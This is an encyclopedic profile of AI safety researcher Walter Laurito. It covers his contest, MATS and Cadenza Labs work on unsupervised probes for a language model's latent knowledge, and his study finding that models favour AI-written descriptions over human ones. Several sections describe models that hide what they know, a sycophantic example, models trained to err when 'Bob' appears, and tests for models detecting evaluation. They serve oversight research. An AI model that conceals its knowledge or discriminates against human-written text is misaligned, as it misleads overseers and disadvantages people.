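# Walter Laurito: career and research at FZI and Cadenza Labs

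## Education, FZI, MATS and the founding of Cadenza Labs

Walter Laurito is a computer scientist who works on AI safety, mostly on ways to tell what a language model internally represents as true and whether its statements match. He is a doctoral student at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and the FZI Research Center for Information Technology, both in Karlsruhe, Germany. He also leads and conducts research at Cadenza Labs, a small AI safety group. *Aletheia's Quest*, Cadenza Labs' web page for a summer 2026 lie-detection contest, lists these roles and names him as one of the contest's two scientific leads.

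Nearly all of his research is joint work. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a way to remove distracting information from a model's internal data before searching it for knowledge. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), written with the Prague researcher Jan Kulveit, tests whether language models prefer text that language models wrote. He also co-authored Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set for lie detectors.

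### Studies and the move to FZI

Public information about Laurito's earlier life comes from *Walter Laurito*, an entry on The Org, a website that compiles staff profiles and is a weaker source than a university's or employer's own page. According to the entry, he holds bachelor's degrees from Hochschule Osnabrück, a university of applied sciences in northern Germany, and the Universidad de Oviedo in Spain, and a master's in computer science from the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university. He worked as a freelance web and mobile developer and held software jobs at companies including Scorpius Forge GmbH and ml webservices. The entry gives no years for these degrees or jobs. It dates his work at FZI from May 2020, and the 2026 contest page and a paper on a 2022 competition independently support at least his affiliation there.

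FZI is an independent foundation for applied computer science. According to innBW's *FZI Research Center for Information Technology*, the centre does research on commission from companies and in collaborative projects, trains specialists, and acts as an "innovation partner" of KIT. Its research priorities range from applied AI and robotics to energy and mobility, so a doctorate on the internals of language models is fairly specialised there.

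### The Minecraft contest of 2022

The 2022 competition was MineRL BASALT, in which teams train agents to carry out tasks in the video game Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports on that year's round and lists Laurito as a co-author affiliated with FZI. The organisers described four tasks in plain English and deliberately supplied no reward function, the formula normally used to score a learning agent's performance. One task was to build a beautiful waterfall and then position the agent for a scenic picture of it, which nobody knows how to capture in a formula. Teams had to rely on human feedback, more than 600 hours of recorded human play, and VPT, an OpenAI model that could already navigate the game world.

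The Karlsruhe team, KABasalt, planned to start by having the agent imitate the recorded players. It would then collect people's preferences between examples of behaviour, use these to train a reward model (a network that predicts which behaviour people would prefer), and use the model's output as the missing reward. Much of the work went into writing code to connect VPT to two widely used open-source toolkits, Imitation and Stable-Baselines3, because VPT did not fit their interfaces.

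KABasalt had the lowest average score of the eleven teams in the published ranking, at −0.38, slightly below the −0.32 of the organisers' own baseline, a plain imitation agent. Human judges watched pairs of videos and picked the agent that had done the task better, and the organisers turned those choices into scores. The winners averaged 0.73, and two expert human players scored above 2. KABasalt beat the baseline on one task, building a village house.

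Even so, two of the five advisers each awarded KABasalt a $1,000 research prize. Advisers read a description of each approach, watched the agent and could look at its score. Milani and colleagues report that the advisers tended to favour elegant and ambitious ideas even when the scores were low. The prizes are evidence that the two advisers thought the approach worth pursuing, but not that it worked.

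Laurito and Robert Klassert are the only authors from Karlsruhe in the preprint. The proceedings version by Milani and colleagues adds Lucas Cazzonelli, Cedric Kulbach, Nicholas Popovic and Marvin Schweizer directly after Laurito. They were probably his teammates, since the author list groups contestants by team.

### A team in the MATS programme

Laurito then joined the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme. The Long-Term Future Fund grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an eight-week programme that pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors. Laurito was in the track of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. The Org lists him as an "AI Safety Scholar" with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the "SERI" in the programme's early name, and this listing probably refers to the same programme.

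At MATS, Laurito was one of four scholars who worked under the name NotodAI Research. Kaarel Hänni described their roles in a LessWrong post, written on behalf of the team, that proposed a general framework for finding concepts inside models. Hänni was the theorist, Laurito and Kay Kozaronek were the experimentalists, and Georgios Kaklamanos was the "distiller/facilitator", who wrote up and presented results. Two outside collaborators, June Ku and Alex Mennen, contributed what Hänni called "a large fraction of the ideas" in the post.

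An earlier post, Kaklamanos and colleagues' *RFC: Possible Ways to Expand on Discovering Latent Knowledge*, gives more detail about the experimentalists. All four took part in every stage of the research, but Laurito and Kozaronek "focus mainly on deploying and running the code". The theory of this period should therefore be credited mostly to Hänni, Ku and Mennen. Laurito mainly tested whether the ideas worked on real models.

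### Activations, probes and latent knowledge

The team had set out to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a 2022 paper by Burns, Ye and colleagues. Burns and his co-authors argued that the usual ways of training language models leave their output a poor guide to what is true. A model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and one trained to write text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot spot. They proposed looking inside the model instead.

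When a language model processes a sentence, it converts the words into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it arrives at a prediction of the next word. The numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a verdict about some property of the text, for instance whether a statement is true. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

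p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. Training a probe means finding good values for θ and b without changing the language model.

The team's example was the question "Are cats mammals?" Someone feeds the question to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the activations for each version of this contrast pair. To train a supervised probe, a person labels the correct version for many such questions and adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels. Training an unsupervised probe requires no labels. It uses the rule that the probabilities of the two versions being true should sum to 1, so if the "yes" version is true with probability 0.9, the "no" version should be true with probability 0.1. Training searches for weights that make this hold across many pairs, in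 the hope that whatever satisfies the rule is the model's own representation of truth.

Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output states it. For example, a model that has learned to agree with users may answer "no" to "Are cats mammals?" when a user insists that cats are reptiles. If the model still represents the fact that cats are mammals, a good probe would return a value near 1 for the question paired with "yes", even though the model's written answer was "no".

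Supervised probes are easier to train and check, and for cats there is no reason to do without labels. Unsupervised probes are meant for questions that people can't answer or are confidently wrong about, where human labels are missing or misleading. The drawback is that, without labels to specify the target, the probe may find some other property that happens to fit the same rule. A commenter under the team's first post raised this problem, giving as a default assumption about machine learning papers that "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring". By autumn 2023 the team was calling this one of the foundational questions of its research area, and said it had been investigating it since April.

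### From NotodAI Research to Cadenza Labs

After the first phase of MATS, the team received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The grant covered April to September 2023. For the first half of that period, the four also attended SERI MATS 3.1, the programme's extension in London. They spent the first two months on a paper with researchers at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. They also helped build elk, a software library that reimplemented the method of Burns and colleagues so that other researchers could run it on several processors at once.

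In September 2023 they split off their own copy of elk. The main version had moved towards supervised probes, and the team thought unsupervised ones had more potential for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Laurito's profile on GitHub, a site for publishing code, features the original elk library, two Cadenza Labs projects and the Karlsruhe Minecraft code. One of the Cadenza projects applied similar ideas to game-playing agents, with students from a Berkeley student group's mentoring programme. This fits The Org's statement that Laurito was a mentor with the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative.

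By then the team had taken the name Cadenza Labs, though some of its YouTube videos still appeared under the old one. Its grant had run out, and in late 2023 it appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. The team described itself as four SERI MATS alumni and asked for enough to pay four people for three months or, preferably, to cover salaries, office space and computing for five people for six months. The members planned to work from Fixed Point, a shared space in Prague, until December 2023 and then from the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI. They had also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund again at the end of October and did not know when to expect a reply.

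It was a difficult time to seek a grant. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the fund had under $1 million in reserve in early July 2023, roughly what it had been spending each month that spring. Monthly applications had risen from 35 in late 2021 to 90, and the fund had temporarily put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants it would otherwise have made.

The public appeal did not cover the shortfall. Manifund's *Cadenza Labs* page lists eight donations totaling $7,710, including a single gift of $5,000. For four people over three months, that is about $640 per person per month. The group can hardly have lived on this, so it must have had other income or members with other jobs, as Laurito had at FZI.

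It is reasonable to call Laurito one of a founding team of four at Cadenza Labs. He was one of four members of NotodAI Research, Cadenza Labs began as four alumni of the same programme under a new name, and he was still there years later. However, neither The Org nor the 2026 contest page uses the word "founder", and the Manifund appeal names the other three members of NotodAI Research but not Laurito, and calls Hänni the group's research lead. The evidence does not support calling Laurito *the* founder or crediting him with the group's original research agenda.

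### Inspect, and a larger role at Cadenza

Outside Cadenza, Laurito contributed code to Inspect, a library that lets researchers test language models on a set of tasks and score the results in a standard way, without writing new software for every test. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, built Inspect. It announced in its *Fourth progress report*, shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, that it had made the platform open source.

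Laurito probably contributed to the Inspect library from outside the UK AI Security Institute, though the contest page describes the work as a contribution to the library "at the UK AI Security Institute", which could mean he was on its staff. Inspect is open source, so people outside the institute can contribute to it, and The Org lists him as working on it as a research engineer with a separate group, the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce.

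Laurito took on a more senior role at Cadenza Labs over the same years. In early 2023 he was one of two experimentalists on a team whose direction Hänni largely set. The Org lists him as a research engineer and team lead at Cadenza. By 2026 he was leading Cadenza's research and sharing the scientific leadership of its contest with Kieron Kretschmar. Kretschmar, a co-author of Liars' Bench and a doctoral researcher at the University of Stuttgart, studies whether models can detect when they are being tested.

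The contest page names two other researchers from the group. Sharan Maiya is a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, on leave to work at Google DeepMind on the identity and character of models. Jord Nguyen was a research fellow at Pivotal Research and Apart Research, two organisations that support newcomers to AI safety. Of the original four (Laurito, Hänni, Kozaronek and Kaklamanos), only Laurito is listed as an organiser.

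## Finding what a model knows without human labels

Human labels can be missing or wrong on hard questions. Even where they are correct, a probe that fits them may be detecting the model's representation of what people believe rather than what is true. A good language model probably represents what people believe, since it learns by predicting what they write. When people are right, their beliefs match the truth, so a high score on those questions doesn't show which one the probe is detecting. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *CCS-Lib*, a paper on software for such probes, and say that it is sometimes crucial to avoid human labels altogether.

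### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains an unsupervised probe on contrast pairs. Before training, the largest difference between the two halves of a pair is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no", which has nothing to do with truth. Burns and colleagues removed this difference by normalising the activations. They subtracted the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, then did the same for the "no" versions. The hope is that the remaining difference is mostly that one half is true and the other false.

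The probe then gives each half a probability of being true, p(+) for "yes" and p(−) for "no". Training adjusts the probe's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

[p(+) − (1 − p(−))]² + min(p(+), p(−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is small when at least one probability is close to 0, so it rewards confidence. If a probe returns 0.9 and 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would be useless, even though its probabilities sum to 1. Its loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25, so training moves the probe away from that solution.

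Swapping the two probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.05, so the loss can't determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of both readings and kept the better one, which requires some labels. They also sketched a way to choose without any labels.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a supervised probe gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model still reached 83.8%. A probe for latent knowledge should behave this way, but the evidence is weak because a prefix of *correctly* answered questions had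 a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

A simpler method did almost as well. It takes the difference between the two halves of each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and splits the pairs at zero. It averaged 70.1% without any explicit rule about probabilities, which raised the question of how much the rule contributed.

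### Searching for concepts by their relations

The MATS team saw CCS as one case of a more general framework, which Hänni wrote up in 2023. In this framework, a researcher lists the relations that a concept must satisfy, turns them into a loss, and searches the model for features that make the loss small. For truth, the relations are that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values and that these values lie near the extremes. A researcher could also add rules of inference, such as that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true.

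Utility, the value a model places on outcomes, shows the appeal better, because nobody has labels for it. But a gamble's utility should equal the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one outcome is worth 10 and another 0, a coin flip between them is worth 5. A researcher could look for a feature that behaves this way without knowing in advance what the model values. However, Hänni pointed out that the expected amount of anything obeys the same relation, so a feature that tracked expected money or expected rainfall would also pass the test.

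Hänni warned that the team had not yet run any of the new experiments and that "it's quite possible the framework ends up leading to nothing in practice". Cadenza Labs later took up one of the proposals, which was to look for an agent's estimate of how good its current situation is. In a progress report on Manifund, the group said that in spring 2024 it had used probes to look for such estimates in networks trained by reinforcement learning.

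The search for concepts became the middle part of a three-part agenda that Cadenza Labs set out in its 2023 appeal on Manifund. The other parts concerned the natural units in which a network computes and the basics of how language models think. The appeal also listed ways in which the whole enterprise might fail:

- The mechanisms inside networks might be too large and messy to describe faithfully, or too alien to make sense of.
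- Editing activations might wreck any coherent thought in the model.
- Progress might come too slowly to reduce the danger from AI.
- It might be a mistake to treat features as directions in activation space.
- A model might have no reason to connect its own concepts to human sentences, in which case it would hold no belief about what a sentence is meant to say.

The last of these is the most serious for CCS, which assumes that the model evaluates the truth of the sentences it reads.

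### The objection from prominent features

In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research directly criticized the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The paper begins with a short proof that a probe can get a perfect CCS score by tracking any yes–no property of the questions, such as whether the text contains the word "banana". The probe returns 1 for the "yes" half and 0 for the "no" half when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

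The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Similarly, when the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

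A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion. Her dislike of capitalism showed only in the worked examples at the start of the prompt, where she always answered wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed from the rest only in their random starting weights, then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies. The principal-component method was mostly unaffected. In ordinary conditions, however, it agreed with CCS far more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which suggests that CCS's consistency rule contributes little. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that both methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

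Farquhar and colleagues also doubted that adding more rules would help. Representing the beliefs of political groups, famous people and fictional characters helps a model predict human text, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar's team expected many. This part of the objection applies to the MATS team's framework as much as to CCS, and is harder to answer than the part about bananas.

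### Cluster-Norm

Laurito's main contribution to this line of work was Cluster-Norm, a method for keeping irrelevant features, such as the word "banana" in a prompt, from misleading the probes. He shared first authorship of the paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, with Sharan Maiya and Grégoire Dhimoïla, and Ho Wan Yeung and Hänni were co-authors. The idea probably grew out of the group's work in 2023 on why CCS lost accuracy unless it normalised each prompt template separately. Cluster-Norm also normalises groups separately, but the groups don't have to be identified in advance.

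The word "banana" can distract a probe even though it appears in both halves of a pair and so should cancel when one half is subtracted from the other. Laurito and his co-authors attribute this to models also representing combinations of features, such as "ends in 'positive' and contains 'banana'". The combination differs between the halves, so it remains after the subtraction, and standard normalisation removes only its average over the whole dataset.

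The method has four steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair.
2. Group the pairs by these averages, using a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which works out the number of groups by itself.
3. Normalise each group separately, treating its "yes" and "no" versions apart as before.
4. Train CCS or the principal-component method on the result.

Step 1 averages each pair to keep the algorithm from grouping true statements with other true ones, because the normalisation would then erase the information about truth that the probe is meant to find. Each pair has one true half and one false half, so truth should cancel in the average, and the groups should form around whatever the halves share, such as an added word. The authors acknowledge that this is an assumption, which they say seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

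A made-up example shows why separate normalisation helps. Suppose each pair is reduced to a single number, the difference between its halves. "Banana" contributes 5 to this number, "shed" contributes 1, and truth adds or subtracts 1. The banana pairs then come out at 6 or 4, and the shed pairs at 2 or 0. If all four values are equally common, the overall mean is 3. Subtracting it leaves 3 and 1 for banana and −1 and −3 for shed, so a probe that splits the pairs at zero sorts them by word. Subtracting each group's own mean, 5 for banana and 1 for shed, leaves +1 and −1 in both groups, which is the contribution of truth alone.

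The main experiments repeated three of Farquhar and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than Chinchilla. The figures are average accuracies.

| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Principal component | Principal component with Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
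| Plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Prompt with instructions to answer literally | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Same instructions, attributed to a professor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Cluster-Norm recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to random words. When the distraction was a stated opinion, it greatly improved CCS but barely improved the principal-component method. Results on five other models were mostly similar, though Phi-2 was an exception on the opinion test. The authors applied Cluster-Norm only to the training data and normalised the test data as a whole, because a probe in use may be given text that belongs to none of the groups found in training. This makes the gains more convincing, since the probe was tested on data that still contained the distraction.

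It is less clear whether the probes are more accurate than simply asking the model. Mistral-7B classified the reviews with 0.86 accuracy when asked directly, without random words in the prompt. Both unsupervised probes were less accurate than this when the prompt included random words. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the direct answers were only 0.59 accurate, well below the 0.77 of CCS with Cluster-Norm. The distractions also suited the method because each split the data into two groups.

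Farquhar and colleagues' result with Alice's unstated opinion did not replicate on Mistral-7B. Nearly all CCS probes stayed accurate without clustering, and none adopted Alice's view of companies. Laurito and his colleagues suspected that a 7-billion-parameter model represents her attitude less clearly than Chinchilla does. The experiment therefore could not show whether Cluster-Norm helps with the most realistic of the distractions.

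In the last three rows of the table, changing the wording of the prompt changed what the probes found, and Cluster-Norm made no difference because there was no separate distraction to remove. Cluster-Norm answers the part of the objection about bananas, but the authors acknowledge that it leaves the deeper part unanswered, since it does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

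### The elk library and VINC-S

The elk library, which the group helped build in 2023, became CCS-Lib. Its paper appeared in October 2025, nearly two years after submission, with Laurito as corresponding author. The library trains CCS probes faster than the original code and has adjustable parameters to deal with the ambiguity over which end of a probe's output means "true". It also trains a supervised probe for comparison. Laurito and colleagues present it as a testbed because, they say, most published code in the field serves to reproduce a single paper.

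The library also includes VINC, an alternative to CCS from a spring 2023 EleutherAI project. Laurito co-wrote the 2024 write-up of its successor, VINC-S, on EleutherAI's blog. VINC-S extends the principal-component method. It looks for a direction along which scores vary a lot between statements, move in opposite ways for a statement and its negation, and stay similar across paraphrases. It can also use labels when available.

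The team tested it on models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with 0.5 as chance. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a basic supervised probe and 0.611 for a version of the principal-component method. The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The term for negation consistency, the idea on which CCS rests, made the results worse over all layers.

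### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

Later analysis supports the suspicion that CCS works mainly by finding prominent directions. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each of the two terms in the CCS loss in turn. CCS scored 93% on a set of Amazon reviews with both terms, 94% without the consistency term, and 67% without the confidence term. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most.

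Schouten and Bloem's replacement method returns a ranked list of candidate directions and measures how strongly each one separates the pairs. On a dataset about causes and effects, where CCS usually did little better than guessing, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Cluster-Norm tries to remove competing directions before training, whereas Schouten and Bloem keep them all for inspection. This is more informative, but someone still has to decide which direction represents truth.

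*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-wrote, had the biggest practical success. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other, then trains the model on them, without probing activations. On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, this matched training on the correct labels. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. The researchers also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

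Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn a great deal without human labels, but their method builds its labels from the model's own predictions of text, so it offers less reassurance about a model whose output hides what it knows. The method also depends on the relevant concept already being prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentions of the sun.

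*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested CCS, the principal-component method and several others on harder data, and found none that was reliable. When the prompt for a mathematics problem included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On a set of political statements, where no distraction had been deliberately added, nearly every method sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual correctness. Fabien Roger, one of the co-authors, had also worked on CCS-Lib.

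The test also exposed problems that Cluster-Norm was not meant to solve. One is imbalanced data. When at least 99% of the computer commands were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 AUROC at telling safe commands from malicious ones. A supervised probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the bigger of two models, but only 0.67 on the smaller. Another is questions without a factual answer. In a web summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a method that marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

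Canavan and colleagues also tried Cluster-Norm, though not on their full set of tests, and judged that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions. Their main worry is that a bad probe could go undetected until it failed catastrophically, because people most need unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers to check against, for example to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways humans would not notice.

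## Do language models prefer text written by language models?

Unlike Laurito's work on probes, *AI-AI Bias* examines only the choices models make, not their internals. He and five co-authors, Benjamin Davis, Peli Grietzer, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm and Jan Kulveit, tested whether a model acting as someone's assistant is more likely to recommend an item when a language model wrote its description. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024. A larger version, with more models writing descriptions and a third dataset, followed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in July 2025.

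Kulveit is a physicist by training. According to MATS's short biography *Jan Kulveit*, he took his doctorate at Charles University in Prague and worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), which studies systems made up of people and AIs. The Center for Theoretical Studies' *Natural and artificial intelligence* page lists him as coordinator of this research at Charles University, with Gavenčiak and Böhm among the contributors. Davis and Grietzer gave Arb Research, also in Prague, as their affiliation in the preprint.

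The collaboration may have begun around the time of Cadenza Labs' planned stay in Prague in late 2023, since the study's code repository contains runs from January 2024. The preprint of *AI-AI Bias* lists Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and Kulveit as equal contributors. Laurito, Davis and Gavenčiak are credited with the code. Gavenčiak and Böhm had written Interlab, a tool that helped extract each model's choice from its free-text answer.

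### Two descriptions of the same item

The design follows experiments on hiring discrimination, such as one in which Swedish employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Laurito and his co-authors likewise kept the item the same and varied its description. They did not label the descriptions, so only the wording could show whether a person or a model had written each one.

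They collected 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models then wrote their own description of each item: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The material they worked from differed between the datasets:

- **Products:** GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features without any promotional prose, and each model wrote an advertisement from the list.
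- **Papers:** Each model read the full paper without its abstract and wrote a new one. The prompt limited the length, because the models' abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long as the human ones.
- **Films:** Each model received only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training.

The film summaries written by language models can therefore differ from the human ones in content as well as style, so this is the least controlled of the comparisons.

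The same five models also served as selectors, choosing between a human-written description and a model-written one. They were prompted to make a decision about the item, such as which of two papers to include in a literature review, rather than to judge the writing. Each selector received every pair twice, in opposite orders.

Sales language may explain a little of the preference for model-written text, but not most of it. The product prompt in the preprint asked the models to make the description attractive to buyers, which tended to produce overstated text. When the researchers also tried a prompt for a plain product listing, selectors chose GPT-4's descriptions about as often as before, while the average rate for GPT-3.5's fell by five to six percentage points.

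### Human judges as a baseline

Model-written text might be clearer or more informative, in which case a model would have good reason to prefer it. *AI-AI Bias* therefore defines bias as the amount by which models choose model-written descriptions more often than people do, on the reasoning that any real sign of quality should influence human readers too.

The authors recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, six for each dataset. The assistants judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often models and people chose the model-written description.

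| Dataset | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The result for products is by far the strongest. Individual models chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time, so the models' preference was not just a stronger version of one that people share. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so quality may account for part of the models' preference. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between models and people.

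Six judges per dataset are too few to measure these gaps precisely. The preprint's human percentages also include "no preference" answers in the total, while the models' percentages leave out unclear answers. Leaving out the "no preference" answers raises the preprint's human figure for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, and for its product descriptions from 28% to 30%. This narrows the gap for papers and hardly affects the one for products.

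In the preprint, Laurito and his coauthors found discrimination only for products and called the result for academic papers inconclusive. They acknowledged that models might be "superhuman" shoppers that notice real signs of quality people miss. They thought this unlikely, but a comparison with human judges can't rule it out.

### The habit of picking by position

Many models tend to pick either the first or the second text in a pair. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this habit from favouring either writer, but the habit still hides preferences. A selector that always picked the first text would score 50%, however good or bad the descriptions were. In the paper's example, a selector picks the first text 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20%, picks the model's text 90% of the time. Its overall score is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, which looks like a weak preference.

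In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Dmitrij Żatuchin, who works at a university of applied sciences in Tallinn, measured how much this matters. Żatuchin rebuilt the study's results from its public data, which cont
ain 21,828 valid trials. All 75 cells, one for each combination of writer, selector and dataset, matched the published values.

Only 27 runs recorded which position the selector picked. In these, the rate of picking the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, and in the median run the order decided 40% of the items. Llama chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among items where it chose the same text in both orders. Removing the items decided by position moved one cell by 42 percentage points, so a single cell is poor evidence about a particular model. The averages are more reliable, because choosing by position pulls scores towards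 50% and can't create a preference for model-written text.

### A shared taste

The preprint was subtitled "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", as was a 2024 workshop version, *AIs Favoring AIs* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues. A reader could easily take this to mean that GPT-4 prefers GPT-4's prose and Llama prefers Llama's. The PNAS version changed "their own generated content" to "communications generated by large language models", which fits the data better.

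Żatuchin tested the narrower claim. Some models write descriptions that every selector likes, and some selectors lean towards model-written text whoever wrote it. Żatuchin removed both effects and asked whether selectors still chose their own model's text more often. The formula for the share of trials in which selector j chose writer i's text is:

share = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error

μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the appeal of the writer, bⱼ is the selector's general leaning, and γ is the own-model premium, which applies only when the writer and selector are the same model. In a complete five-by-five table, γ equals the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. On products, selectors chose their own model's text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so γ is 0.013.

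The premium was −0.010 for papers, 0.054 for films and 0.019 overall. To test whether the overall premium could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which selector counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen gave a premium at least as large, so the exact p-value is 17/120, or 0.14. The cells varied several times more than the sampling of trials could explain, so the individual trials were not independent evidence, and an ordinary regression on them would have made the premium look highly significant.

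The study did not find that models prefer their own text overall, though it had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 0.034 and a 97% chance of detecting one of 0.05. A smaller own-model preference may exist, but it would be minor next to the gap of 41 to 59 percentage points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions. Żatuchin declares a competing interest: he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The result matters to such a company because, if models share the same taste, one text could appeal to all of them.

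A preference for text written by AI is also different from a preference for AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of the recommendation lists, usually in first place. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. The models were not comparing texts by different writers, so these results neither confirm nor weaken the study by Laurito and his co-authors.

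### The exchange in PNAS

In September 2025, PNAS published *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter by Zekai Yu, a computer scientist at Hangzhou Dianzi University. Yu (2025) praised the study but doubted that it had measured discrimination based on who wrote a text. The models weren't told who the writers were, so they might only have been responding to stylistic regularities. Yu also suggested that human texts, especially by amateurs, might be less polished. If models learn to prefer effective communication, their choices could reflect efficiency rather than prejudice, and the right remedy might be to give more people access to AI writing tools.

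*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers that experts typically write two of the three kinds of human text, the abstracts and the product descriptions. It says that researchers put great effort into their abstracts and that online sellers often hire professionals. This is convincing for abstracts, but the claim about products is about sellers in general and doesn't show who wrote these 109 descriptions. Volunteers wrote the third kind, the Wikipedia summaries.

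The better answer is the human baseline. If the models' texts were simply more effective, the research assistants should have preferred them as often as the models did. One could still object that models are more effective at persuading other models, but Kulveit and colleagues replied that this is the risk they set out to study.

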